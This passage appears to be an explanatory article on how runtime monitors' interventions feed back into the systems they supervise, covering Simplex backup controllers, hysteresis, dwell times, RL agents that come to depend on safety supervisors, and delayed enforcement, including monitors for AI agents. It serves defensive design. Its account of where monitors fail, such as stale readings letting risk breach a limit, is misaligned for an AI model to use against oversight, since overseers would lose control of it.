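# When a monitor's interventions change the system it watches: feedback between runtime decisions and later risk

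## How a monitor's decisions change what it observes next

A runtime monitor watches a system while it runs, estimates its risk, and can intervene. The system may be a vehicle, a population of users, a ward of patients, or an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out a task through a series of actions. An intervention is anything the monitor does to the system, such as blocking or correcting an action, slowing or stopping the system, taking over control, or escalating the decision to a person.

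A monitor that intervenes changes what it observes next. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes an incident over Arizona in May 2016, when a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system predicted that the aircraft would hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled it up, preventing the crash it had predicted.

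Engineers call such an arrangement a closed loop: the monitor's decisions affect the state that it later observes. The state consists of the facts about a system at one moment that, together with its inputs, determine what it does next. Åström and Murray (2008), in *Feedback Systems*, give the planets as an example. Their present positions and velocities are enough to predict their motion, and nobody needs to know where they were last year. In a closed loop each part drives the other, so simple reasoning from cause to effect runs in a circle, and one has to analyse the whole. Two lines capture it:

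next state = F(present state, intervention, chance)

intervention = G(monitor's estimate of the state)

F describes how the supervised system changes, and G is the monitor's rule. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) gives both a probabilistic form for a deployed AI system. The monitor cannot observe the system's state directly, so it infers a probability distribution over the state from observed behaviour. It summarises this distribution as risk ratings for the system's data, hardware and model, and chooses an intervention using only those ratings. It might cut the computing budget, disable code execution or require human approval before risky steps. These interventions change the probabilities of the system's next actions without dictating which one it takes, and the monitor then updates its estimate from behaviour it helped to produce.

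### A worked example

Suppose a single number, the risk level, describes the system's state. Risk starts at 0 and must stay below 10. It rises by 2 per step when the system runs freely and falls by 3 per step when the monitor restricts the system. The monitor does so whenever risk is 6 or more, that is, whenever two more free steps would bring risk to 10 or above. The process is deterministic, and the monitor reads the risk level perfectly.

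| Step | Risk | Monitor's decision | Risk two steps later if the system runs freely | Actual risk two steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | allow | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | allow | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | allow | 8 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | restrict | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | allow | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | allow | 9 | 4 |
| 6 | 7 | restrict | 11 | 6 |
| 7 | 4 | allow | 8 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | restrict | 10 | 5 |

From step 8 the risk returns to 3 and repeats the values 3, 5, 7, 4, 6 indefinitely. It never exceeds 7, so the breach that the monitor forecasts at every restriction never happens, but the system never settles either. Åström and Murray find this oscillation typical of on-off control, which a simple household thermostat uses, because a small change in the measured quantity switches the correction from nothing to its maximum. Here the monitor applies no restriction at a risk of 5 and a full restriction at 6. A separate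 threshold for lifting the restriction would change the pattern, and a delay in the monitor's response would raise the peak.

### Safe without being stable

The safe set is the set of acceptable states, which the monitor tries to keep the system within. For Hobbs and colleagues, a state is acceptable only if the system can still avoid failure from it, so they exclude a car that is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, but it cannot stop in time. Which states qualify therefore depends on the monitor as well as on the system. In the example, a risk of 8 is safe when the monitor restricts at 6, since the next value is 5. If the monitor waited until 9, a risk of 8 would rise unrestricted to 10. Under that rule no starting level is safe, since even a start at 9 leads to 6, then 8, then 10.

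Stability, unlike safety, is the tendency of a system to return to its intended condition after a disturbance. Often that condition is an equilibrium, a state in which the system stays once it gets there. The example has no equilibrium because risk moves by 2 or 3 at every step. Instead, it has a limit cycle, a repeating oscillation that the system settles into and does not leave by itself. If a disturbance pushes risk up to 9, it returns to 6 and the same five values, and a start from any whole number between 0 and 9 also leads to those values. Risk therefore always stays within the safe set but never settles at one value. A system can also reach an equilibrium without staying safe, as when its risk climbs to 11, outside the safe set, before coming to rest at 4.

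*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the distinction to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who introduced the notion of safety for programs in 1977. Safety means that bad things never happen, while other requirements are that good things eventually happen. The paper also explains why a designer should not simply require stability in order to get safety. The standard proof of stability makes every smaller region around the target inescapable too, which restricts the system far more than safety needs. In the example, it would forbid risk from ever rising from 3 to 5, though 5 is harmless. A pure safety requirement allows that rise, and for the same reason it allows endless switching. Whether the switching matters depends on how disruptive each restriction is. Few people mind a thermostat's small swings in temperature, but an agent that loses access to its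 tools on two steps out of every five may never finish its work.

### Forecasts with and without the monitor

In the last two columns of the table, a system at a risk of 6 has a forecast of 10 if it runs freely and 5 if the monitor is in place. Both forecasts are correct. The monitor should use the first to decide whether to restrict the system. An operator should use the second, which includes the monitor's later interventions, to see how much risk remains.

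The same ambiguity arises in medical statistics. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a patient's risk if treatment never starts from the risk under usual care, in which some patients will start treatment later. Its example is QRISK3, which calculates the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. QRISK3's developers used records of people who were not taking statins at the outset, and ignored that some began later. Because statins lower that risk, QRISK3's estimate is too low for a person who will never take them, and a doctor who reads it as the untreated risk will treat too few people.

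A forecast that includes interventions also holds only for the policy it assumes. If the monitor in the example did nothing at 6 because the forecast of 5 was reassuring, risk would go to 8 instead of 3. Banerjee and Raju account for this in the conditions for CENTRY, which bounds the probability of exceeding a risk budget over a chosen horizon only if the estimated probabilities are well calibrated for the policy in use, including its later interventions. They treat this calibration as something to establish for each deployment, and the bound does not apply where no permitted policy satisfies the conditions.

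Researchers call a prediction performative if it changes the outcomes it is about because people or machines act on it. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the idea to work by Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon in the 1950s. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that accurate performative predictions are always achievable, however they influence the data, but also showed that they are often undesirable. If the monitor in the example warned at 6 and then did nothing, its predictions would be perfectly accurate, but risk would still reach 10 two steps later.

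### Three routes back to the monitor

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts the feedback loops around automated decisions by what the decision changes: who the system assesses next, the person's real characteristics, the measured features, the outcome, or the model's training data. For a runtime monitor, these five kinds of loop reduce to three, which need different remedies.

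An intervention can change the state directly, as when a restriction lowers risk from 6 to 3. Designers intend this effect, but an intervention can also raise risk. Pagan and colleagues cite a lender that charges a higher interest rate to a borrower its model rates as risky, which makes default more likely.

An intervention can also change how the supervised system behaves afterwards. Speech-recognition products that work poorly for non-native speakers may drive those speakers away, leaving developers with recordings mostly from native speakers. In the example, suppose the first restriction makes the system work faster, so that every later free step adds 5 to the risk instead of 2. The path becomes 0, 2, 4, 6, 3, 8, 5, 10. The breach happens even though the monitor applied its rule correctly, because the rule was based on the system's behaviour before the first restriction. The state must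 now include the record of past interventions as well as the risk level, because a free step from a risk of 3 leads to 5 if the monitor has never restricted the system and to 8 if it has.

The last way a monitor's decisions affect what it observes is by changing the data people use to judge or retrain it. In the original example, the monitor has issued seven warnings by step 20 and no breach has occurred, so an auditor who compares warnings with breaches counts all seven as false. If she then raises the threshold from 6 to 8, risk peaks at 9, there is still no breach, and the warnings still look false. She then raises the threshold to 9, and risk reaches 10 on the fifth step. She could not have predicted from her records that the second increase would turn out differently from the first.

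Retraining can build errors into a monitor when its interventions affect the outcomes it learns from. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) presents a robot monitor that refits the last layer of its neural network after every episode, according to whether the episode failed. If its alarms also stopped or rescued the robot, a recorded success after an alarm could mean that the alarm was unnecessary or that it prevented a failure.

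Measuring an intervention's effect requires knowing what would have happened without it, which a simulation can show. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the complete state of simulated robots at intervals, restored it, and ran the same moment forward with and without a scripted recovery manoeuvre, 128,340 times in all. In one set of 66 failed runs, 14 contained a moment from which carrying on would still have met the researchers' criterion of a roughly even chance of success. With the recovery manoeuvre also available, the number rose to 34, but in other conditions the manoeuvre made recovery less likely. They also calculated that, when an alarm stops and restarts a run, even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would do more harm than good if it raised false alarms on more than 2.0 to 3.3 per cent of successful runs, because the needless resets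 would outweigh the benefit of stopping failures early. A monitor can therefore predict failure well and still do harm when someone acts on its alarms. The method depends on restoring a state exactly, which is rarely possible with a patient or a live payment system.

### Why the question arises for AI agents

A monitor that supervises an agent over many steps can observe the effects of its own earlier decisions, whereas a filter that checks a single chatbot answer has little chance to. Cruz (2026), in *AI Runtime Infrastructure*, describes runs of dozens or hundreds of steps, during which a supervising layer observes the agent, changes its inputs or course, and observes the result. He requires that layer to keep track of its earlier interventions. The design in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), for agents that control robots, also bases each decision partly on past approvals, interruptions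 and rollbacks. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that rules should apply to a proposed action together with the steps that led to it. For instance, sending an email may be harmless by itself but a serious leak if the agent has just opened a confidential file.

The range of interventions has also widened. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) specifies seven responses to an action in a business workflow: allow it, allow it under observation, ask for missing evidence, escalate, pause, deny, or roll back an effect that has already occurred. The controller also rechecks an approval if the case changes before the action takes effect. Most of these responses leave the agent running with new information and often an unfinished task, so the monitor then has to evaluate what the agent does next.

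Standard methods from control theory can establish stability for a system that adapts slowly or switches between modes infrequently enough, as Eslami and Yu (2026) note in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*. But an AI agent inside a control loop may adapt, switch and respond late all at once, and mechanisms that are harmless separately can destabilise the system in combination. Statistical guarantees for agent monitors are narrower still. *Learn then Bet* (2026) pairs simple monitors, such as one that reacts to two tool errors in a row, with a rule for deciding when the evidence justifies intervening. Its guarantees cover false interventions and detection, but not how an intervention affects the rest of the run, which depends on the application.

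## A backup controller that takes over and hands control back

Control engineers have studied what happens after an intervention most closely when the intervention replaces the whole controller. The standard arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which engineers at Carnegie Mellon University described in the 1990s. Its primary controller, which may be a neural network or a human pilot, does the work well, but nobody has verified that it is safe. Its backup controller is simpler and usually slower, but engineers have checked that it keeps the system safe. The monitor, called the decision module, chooses at every step which of the two controls the system.

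Hobbs and colleagues explain that this design is attractive because its safety proof doesn't involve the primary controller. The proof gets no harder as the primary grows more complex, and engineers can replace the primary without redoing the proof. The decision module needs a rule for taking over and a rule for handing control back. A bad takeover rule causes accidents, and the rule for handing back determines how the system behaves over the long run, even though a bad one may never cause an accident.

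### When to take over

The decision module has to switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent a failure. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) therefore defines a recoverable set of safe states. If the backup takes over in any of these states, it will keep the system within the set from then on.

In the running example, restriction is the backup controller. It lowers the risk immediately from any level, so every level below 10 is recoverable. If restriction took effect one step late, a risk of 8 would still be within the limit but would no longer be recoverable, because the risk would reach 10 before it began to fall.

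Their takeover condition uses a function h of the state x that is positive inside the recoverable set and zero at its edge. The decision module switches to the backup when

h(x) < d

where d is the most that h can fall in one step if the primary does the worst thing available to it. As long as h is at least d, one more step cannot carry the system out of the recoverable set. In the running example h is the distance below 10 and d is 2. A one-step rule would therefore let the system run freely until the risk reached 8. The monitor restricts at 6, so it has one step in hand.

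### When to hand back

If a monitor returns control as soon as the takeover condition stops holding, the system can switch rapidly between the primary and the backup, which engineers call chattering. This can happen in the running example because the monitor uses a single threshold, at 6, for both takeover and return. If the primary is still heading for the boundary when it regains control, it soon crosses the threshold again and the backup has to take over again.

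More frequent checks make the switching worse. Suppose the monitor checks ten times per step, so that the risk rises by 0.2 or falls by 0.3 between checks. The risk then stays between 5.7 and 6.1. Over five of the original steps, the monitor switches the restriction on or off 40 times instead of four.

The usual remedy is hysteresis, a stricter threshold for ending an intervention than for starting it. For example, the monitor might still restrict the system when the risk reaches 6 but release it only when the risk falls to 0.

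| Step | Risk, single threshold | Decision | Risk, with hysteresis | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | allow | 0 | allow |
| 1 | 2 | allow | 2 | allow |
| 2 | 4 | allow | 4 | allow |
| 3 | 6 | restrict | 6 | restrict |
| 4 | 3 | allow | 3 | restrict |
| 5 | 5 | allow | 0 | allow |
| 6 | 7 | restrict | 2 | allow |
| 7 | 4 | allow | 4 | allow |
| 8 | 6 | restrict | 6 | restrict |
| 9 | 3 | allow | 3 | restrict |
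| 10 | 5 | allow | 0 | allow |

The path becomes 0, 2, 4, 6, 3 and repeats. The monitor still restricts the system on two steps out of five. No threshold can change that share, because the rises and falls in a repeating cycle must be equal, and three free steps that each add 2 balance two restricted steps that each subtract 3. But the monitor now switches twice per cycle instead of four times, and it would still switch only twice in the same period if it checked ten times as often. Each cycle also has three free steps in a row, while the old rule never allowed more than two in a row after the first restriction. After that restriction, an agent whose task needs three uninterrupted steps with its tools could finish it only under the new rule.

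The limit cycle remains, and hysteresis widens it, with the risk now swinging between 0 and 6 instead of 3 and 7. Hysteresis also keeps the system restricted after the immediate danger has passed.

Mehmood and colleagues build the same gap into their condition for handing back, which is

h(x) > m × d

with m greater than 1. The decision module waits until the state is so far inside the recoverable set that the takeover condition cannot hold again for at least m steps, whatever the primary does. They chose this form to prevent frequent switching. In the running example, the gap of 6 between the two thresholds gives three free steps at a rise of 2 each.

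A designer can also impose a dwell time, a minimum time that the system must spend in one mode before switching. A minimum of two restricted steps would produce the same path as the thresholds of 6 and 0. The minimum has to apply only while the backup is in control. If the monitor had to leave the system free for at least five steps after each release, the risk would climb from 0 to 10.

These delays aren't needed for safety alone. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) use a backup that hasn't been verified. At each step, the backup proposes a sequence of commands that begins with the primary's next command. The decision module simulates the sequence and accepts it only if it would keep the system safe permanently. Otherwise, the module carries out the next command from the last sequence it accepted. Because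 the module always has a checked sequence to follow, the system stays safe even if both controllers perform badly, provided the model used for the checks is accurate. In one simulation, 15 F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks crossed a circle and stayed 1,500 feet apart. Without the decision module, the same networks caused a collision.

This design returns control to the primary at the first step for which a checked plan exists, so its safety proof does not limit how often control switches between the primary and the backup. The proof would hold even for a module that rejected every new plan. The paper therefore adds a second theorem, on transparency, which shows that the primary keeps control throughout if its commands are always recoverable, the backup finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan.

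### Two stable controllers can be unstable together

Frequent switching can wear out a motor or interrupt a task. Worse, it can make a system diverge even when each controller alone would bring it to rest.

Suppose a vehicle has a position error and a speed error. In one step, controller A removes the speed error but sets the position error to twice the previous speed error. Controller B instead removes the position error but sets the speed error to twice the previous position error. Either controller, used alone, clears both errors within two steps. For instance, if the position error is 1 and the speed error is 0, one step of B leaves a position error of 0 and a speed error of 2, and a second step of B brings both to 0.

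If the two controllers alternate at every step, B turns the position error of 1 into a speed error of 2, A turns that into a position error of 4, B turns that into a speed error of 8, and the error keeps doubling. This happens because each controller increases the error before reducing it, and the switch comes before the reduction. A dwell time of two steps, which keeps each controller running for at least two steps before a switch, eliminates the problem.

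Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, proved a general result of this kind. Switching among stable linear systems gives a stable system if the switching is slow on average. Their condition limits the number of switches N in any period of length T:

N ≤ N₀ + T/τ

Here τ is the average dwell time, and N₀ is an allowance for short bursts of switching. An ordinary dwell-time rule requires every gap between switches to last at least τ, but the average version permits some shorter gaps as long as longer ones make up for them.

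How large τ must be depends on how much each controller can worsen the error before reducing it. Suppose that under any one controller the error after a time T is at most c × e^(−rT) times its starting value. The number r is the rate at which the error decays, and c, which is at least 1, allows for the temporary worsening. Every switch can cost another factor of c, so after N switches the error is at most c^(N+1) × e^(−rT) times its starting value. Putting the limit on N into this expression shows that the error must die away if

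τ > ln(c)/r

If c = 4 and r = 0.5 per second, the average dwell time must exceed (ln 4)/0.5, or about 2.8 seconds. With τ = 4 seconds and N₀ = 2, the system may switch at most 17 times in a minute, and by the end of that minute the error is below 1 per cent of its starting value. With τ = 2 seconds, it may switch 32 times, and the same calculation gives an upper bound on the error of nearly seven million times its starting value. The system might still behave well, but the condition no longer guarantees it.

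Hespanha and Morse also showed that one form of hysteresis can produce switching that is slow on average, which brings it under the same theorem. The theorem assumes that every mode is stable, but in Simplex nobody has verified the primary controller. If the primary is faulty, leaving it in control longer gives it more time to do harm. The theorem then does not apply, and safety depends on the takeover rule. The dwell time still gives the backup time to finish the recovery.

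Engineers can also avoid the abrupt change by gradually blending the two controllers' commands, but the commands may then cancel each other and leave the system at an unwanted equilibrium.

### A delivery robot with a fixed dwell time

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) applied these ideas to a wheeled robot that delivers parcels along a pavement 2 metres wide. The robot had to stay within 1 metre of its planned path. The primary controller was a neural network trained on recordings of other controllers. The backup controller steered towards a point on the path 1 metre ahead and limited the robot to 0.5 metres per second, half its top speed.

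To find out when the backup could recover, they simulated it from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each, about 1.2 million runs. A run counted as a recovery if the robot came within 0.1 metres of the path and stayed there for at least 1.5 seconds. The starting states from which the backup reliably recovered formed its region of attraction, and from those states the robot never strayed more than 0.681 metres. They then shrank the region by 0.05 metres, the distance the robot can cover between two decisions, and made the decision module switch to the backup whenever the robot left the smaller region.

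After a takeover, the backup controller keeps control for a dwell time of at least 12.45 seconds, the longest recovery in the simulations. It then returns control to the primary only when the primary's next action would keep the robot inside the region. Because of this minimum, the average time between switches cannot stay below about 6.2 seconds for long.

They ran each controller 30 times on a curved track and 30 times on a track with square corners.

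| Primary controller, square track | Largest deviation alone | Largest deviation with Simplex | Average speed alone | Average speed with Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 1.375 m | 0.708 m | 0.730 m/s | 0.492 m/s |
| Training cut short on purpose | 2.753 m | 0.936 m | 0.805 m/s | 0.500 m/s |

Both versions stayed within the limit, but the protection removed most of the faster controller's speed advantage. The backup alone averaged 0.490 metres per second on this track, so the robot gained almost no speed from having a primary. The dwell time largely explains this. In 12.45 seconds the backup drives about 6 metres, and the sides of the track were only 7.5 to 10 metres long, so after a corner triggered a takeover, the robot was close to the next corner before the primary could return. On the curved track, the backup seldom had to take over from the fully trained primary, which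 drove at the same speed with Simplex as without it.

The deviation of 0.936 metres also exceeds the 0.681 metres that the simulations had suggested as the worst case. Jäger and colleagues attribute this to sharp turns that their random paths did not contain. The robot stayed safe because the 1 metre limit was well above the estimate. The same deviation would have broken a limit set closer to 0.681 metres. Jäger and colleagues suggest using an average dwell time to let the primary controller drive more of the time, though this would require stricter monitoring.

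### Handing back by position instead of by clock

A fixed dwell time makes the robot wait as long as the worst case requires, even after an easy recovery. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, from the same group, use the robot's location instead. They certify a small region around the path in which the backup always converges. For each range of path curvature, they then compute the larger set of states from which the backup is sure to reach that region without breaking the 1-metre limit. While the robot drives, the decision module uses only the sets for the curvatures just ahead, which gives the primary controller more room than a single set valid for every curve would.

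The primary gets control back when

V(x) ≤ α × c

V combines the robot's position and heading errors into one number, c is the value of V at the edge of the small region, and α is a hysteresis factor between 0 and 1. According to Jäger and colleagues, this makes dwell times unnecessary, because switched-systems theory guarantees stability under any switching once the robot is inside the region. But that guarantee applies only if all the controllers reduce V. The unverified primary might not, so after it regains control, the robot's safety again depends on the takeover rule.

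The design also uses several backups, and the decision module lets the primary continue as long as at least one of them could recover from the predicted next state. During a recovery it may change to another backup, but only to one with a shorter worst-case recovery time. Because of this rule and the finite number of backups, the recovery cannot keep switching between them.

In an idealised simulation, the researchers reversed the primary controller's steering for three seconds and ran each configuration 1,000 times. No run broke the limit. With two backups available, the robot was on average 0.439 metres from the path when the decision module took over, compared with 0.406 and 0.392 metres with only one backup, so the primary kept control for slightly longer. Recovery took 2.5 seconds on average, between the 2.3 and 2.8 seconds measured with each backup alone.

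Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model fails when the real system departs far enough from the model, and this happened with the physical robot. Predicting one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough in the idealised simulation, but on the real robot it allowed deviations of more than 11 metres. With a prediction of 0.5 seconds, the configurations with a single backup kept the robot within the limit in all 86 interventions. The configuration with two backups exceeded the limit in 3 of 43 interventions, and these failures occurred when the decision module switched directly to the faster backup during a recovery. Only a prediction of 0.75 seconds kept every configuration safe. The numbers are small, but they suggest that each additional switch needs its own safety margin, even where it is safe in theory.

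The experiments provide little evidence about hysteresis. In a more realistic simulation, with wheel slip and sensor noise, changing α between 0.8 and 1 had no systematic effect. This is not very surprising, because even when α is 1, there is a wide gap between the boundary for taking over and the region inside it for handing back control.

In the final test, a neural network trained on manual driving drove the robot around an urban track, with a prediction horizon of 0.6 seconds. Excluding takeovers at the start and end of the track, the backup controller took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path.

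### A primary controller that learns under protection

So far we have assumed that interventions don't change the primary controller itself. If the primary learns while the backup protects it, each intervention also changes what it learns. It may learn to act safely without the backup, or it may come to rely on being corrected.

An agent can come to rely on the supervisor because of how its training data is recorded. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns to repeat those that bring a high reward. Suppose an agent controlling a spacecraft proposes full thrust, and the supervisor replaces this with gentle braking. If the record pairs the proposal with the reward that followed, the reward for braking is attributed to full thrust. The agent never experiences the collision that full thrust would have caused.

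Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tested this by training 880 agents, ten with different random seeds for each of 88 combinations of task, learning algorithm, supervisor and training set-up. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. To dock, the craft had to come within 20 metres of its target at less than 0.2 metres per second, and its speed limit fell as it approached. After training, they ran each agent 100 times with the supervisor on and 100 times with it off.

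The study compared two ways of intervening. A Simplex supervisor hands control to a backup controller at the last moment. A safety filter changes the proposed action only as much as needed to keep the system in the safe set. Each came in an explicit version, which uses a safe set defined in advance, and an implicit version, which simulates the backup controller to check whether the system could still recover. Some agents trained without a supervisor, some with one, and some with one and a small penalty for every intervention.

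The table gives the percentage of successful dockings in two dimensions, first with the supervisor on and then with it off. The agents learned with PPO, which improves a policy using the actions the policy has just taken.

| Supervisor | Trained without it | Trained with it, no penalty | Trained with it, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Simplex | 60 → 47 | 85 → 83 | 88 → 89 |
| Implicit Simplex | 73 → 27 | 92 → 34 | 73 → 46 |
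| Explicit filter | 61 → 37 | 96 → 23 | 93 → 80 |
| Implicit filter | 49 → 20 | 96 → 19 | 95 → 77 |

Hamilton and colleagues call an agent dependent if its performance drops significantly when they switch the supervisor off. They conclude that agents sometimes become dependent and that training with a supervisor always carries this risk. The clearest cases are the agents trained with filters but no penalty, whose success falls from 96 per cent to 23 or 19 per cent.

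They also write that only agents trained with a supervisor can become dependent on it, but their results call for caution. Agents that had never trained with the implicit Simplex supervisor also did far worse without it, at 27 per cent instead of 73. A supervisor can help a weak agent to dock, so part of the drop when it is removed reflects that help, and only the rest can come from training with it. For the implicit Simplex supervisor, the drop was 46 points in agents trained without it and 58 in agents trained with it, which is weak evidence of learned dependence. For the filters, the drop grew from 24 to 73 points and from 29 to 77.

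Even there, supervised training did not always leave agents less capable on their own. With the implicit filter off, agents trained under it docked in 19 per cent of runs, compared with 20 per cent for agents trained without it. The training had taught them to dock with the filter's help but had not improved their docking without it. Chance also has a large effect on the results. The agents in the first column all had the same unsupervised training, yet their success without a supervisor ranges from 20 to 47 per cent between groups of ten, so smaller differences in the table are weak evidence that training made a difference.

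An agent can also dock successfully without staying safe. Agents trained under the explicit Simplex supervisor without a penalty docked almost as often when the supervisor was off, but they broke a speed limit on an average of 155 out of 230 steps. With the penalty, they broke one on about 1 step in 700. The penalty improved safety much less for agents trained under the filters. Even with the penalty, they learned to dock but relied on the filter to keep them within the speed limit. When unsupervised, they still docked in nearly 80 per cent of runs but broke a limit on about 40 per cent of the steps.

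In three dimensions, the drops without a penalty were smaller, between 5 and 14 points for three of the supervisors. The implicit filter failed differently there, by intervening at every step. The same agents docked in 80 per cent of runs without the filter and 3 per cent with it.

One training set-up recorded the supervisor's action as if the agent had chosen it. With PPO, this worked worst of all the set-ups, even though it should teach the agent the right action directly. Those agents almost never learned to dock, with or without the supervisor. On the pendulum, they lasted all 200 steps with the supervisor but an average of 65 without it. Hamilton and colleagues suspect that the corrections kept the agents from exploring alternatives near the boundary.

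Their recommendations follow from these results:

- Where violations during training do no harm, as in a simulator, train without a supervisor and penalise the violations. In two-dimensional docking, these agents succeeded in 68 to 93 per cent of unsupervised runs and broke a limit on about one step per run.
- Where training itself must be safe, use a supervisor and penalise each intervention.
- Prefer an explicit Simplex supervisor. It waits until the last moment, so the agent gathers more varied experience than under a filter that keeps nudging it away from the boundary.
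- Put a well-designed reward before safe exploration.

They also report that PPO benefited more from supervision than SAC, an algorithm that explores more widely. But SAC agents rarely learned to dock under any set-up, so the docking results show little about how much they depend on supervision. The study did not vary the size of the penalty.

More recent work suggests that a learning controller can learn to operate without needing its backup. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, trained agents to balance a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a simulated drone, and to decide how long to wait before each new command. A backup took over whenever a one-step prediction crossed a safety threshold. The agent lost 100 points of reward for each override, and it could observe whether the backup had taken over on the previous step. After training, the agents trained with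 the SAC algorithm needed no overrides in any of the three tasks.

An agent that triggers no overrides would behave identically on the same runs without the supervisor, so the absence of overrides is good evidence that the agent is independent under the conditions of the test. Frequent overrides, however, don't show that an agent depends on the supervisor. In the docking experiment, the explicit filter intervened on 135 steps per run for agents trained without a supervisor but with penalties for violations. With the filter off, those agents broke a limit on only about one step per run. A high rate of intervention may therefore mean that the agent needs the supervisor or only that the supervisor is cautious, and telling which requires a simulator test with the supervisor off.

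Haroon and colleagues also tried PPO on the pendulum, and the results don't fit well with those of the earlier study. Whatever the settings, the agent either fell back on the shortest permitted wait or kept triggering the backup. They suggest that algorithms that store and reuse past experience, as SAC does, learn more easily from rare, heavy penalties. The two studies used different tasks and penalty sizes, so neither shows that one algorithm is better suited to training under a supervisor.

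Having a backup during training helped. Without it, agents learned to wait only about half to four-fifths as long between commands, and in two of the tasks they strayed much further from their targets. Replacing the hard override with an adjustable penalty led to safety violations on up to 35 per cent of steps in the drone task. These comparisons concern agents that never had a backup, as the researchers did not remove it from agents that had learned with one.

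An agent that rarely needs its backup can come to need it again when conditions change. One agent, trained on the pole and cart with an algorithm other than SAC, triggered overrides on 0.04 per cent of steps. When the researchers reduced the mass by 30 per cent, the figure rose to 14 per cent, and the agent shortened its waits by more than a third. Every run stayed stable, but the backup now did part of the work that the agent had previously done alone.

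## Enforcement that acts on old information

The backup controllers in the previous section acted on readings that were a fraction of a second old. Many monitors have to act on much older readings. Moderators may reach a post hours after users report it, and a financial supervisor may learn of a bank's position only when the bank files its next return. In the running example, a two-step delay is enough to make a sound rule fail.

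Suppose the monitor still restricts the system whenever its reading is 6 or more, but the reading is one or two steps old. The monitor lets the system run freely until the first reading arrives. The risk cannot fall below 0.

| Step | Risk, no delay | Risk, one-step delay | Risk, two-step delay | What the monitor reads (two-step delay) | Decision (two-step delay) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing yet | allow |
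| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | nothing yet | allow |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | allow |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 | allow |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 4 | allow |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 6 | restrict |
| 6 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 8 | restrict |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 10 | restrict |
| 8 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 7 | restrict |
| 9 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 4 | allow |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | allow |

With a delay of one step, the risk peaks at 8. With a delay of two steps, it reaches the limit of 10 at step 5 and again every nine steps after that. The monitor makes mistakes in both directions. At step 4 it leaves the system unrestricted when the risk is 8, because its delayed reading is 4. At step 8 it restricts the system when the risk is 1, because its delayed reading is 7. Hysteresis and dwell time don't help, because they postpone the end of a restriction, and the first breach comes before any restriction has begun.

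A lower threshold helps. If the monitor restricts at a reading of 4, the risk peaks at 8 even with the two-step delay. But the system is then restricted 50% of the time instead of 40%, partly because the monitor keeps restricting after the risk has reached 0.

The monitor could also update the old reading using its own record of what it has done since. At step 3 it receives the step 1 reading, a risk of 2. It has since allowed two free steps, each adding 2, so the present risk must be 6 and it should restrict. This method reproduces the no-delay column exactly, but only while the system responds as predicted. If free steps began to add 5 instead of 2, as in the earlier variation where the first restriction made the system work faster, the estimate could be too low by 6 after two free steps.

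### A population that adapts to late punishment

The system in the example does not care whether the monitor restricts it. People and learning programs usually do, and they change their behaviour when they notice that enforcement is weak. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, models a population of this kind. Each agent either complies with an institution's rules or breaks them, which Itkin calls radical behaviour, and the share x of rule-breakers changes at the rate

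dx/dt = x(1 − x)[a − C × p(x(t − Δ))]

Here a is what an agent gains by breaking the rules instead of complying, before any punishment, C is the cost of being punished, and p is the probability of punishment. This probability depends on the delay Δ because the institution sets today's punishment according to the share of rule-breakers a time Δ ago. The bracket is the average net gain from breaking the rules, and the share of rule-breakers grows when it is positive and shrinks when it is negative. The factor x(1 − x) slows the change when nearly everyone behaves alike. Biologists and economists use an equation of this form, called the replicator equation, to describe how successful strategies spread.

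The probability of punishment follows an S-shaped curve:

p(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−k(x − x_c)))

It equals one half when the share of rule-breakers is x_c. The number k sets how sharply the institution responds. When k is small, punishment rises gradually with rule-breaking, and when k is large, the institution switches abruptly from tolerance to a crackdown.

The population is in equilibrium when breaking the rules brings no net gain, which happens at the share x* where

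p(x*) = a/C

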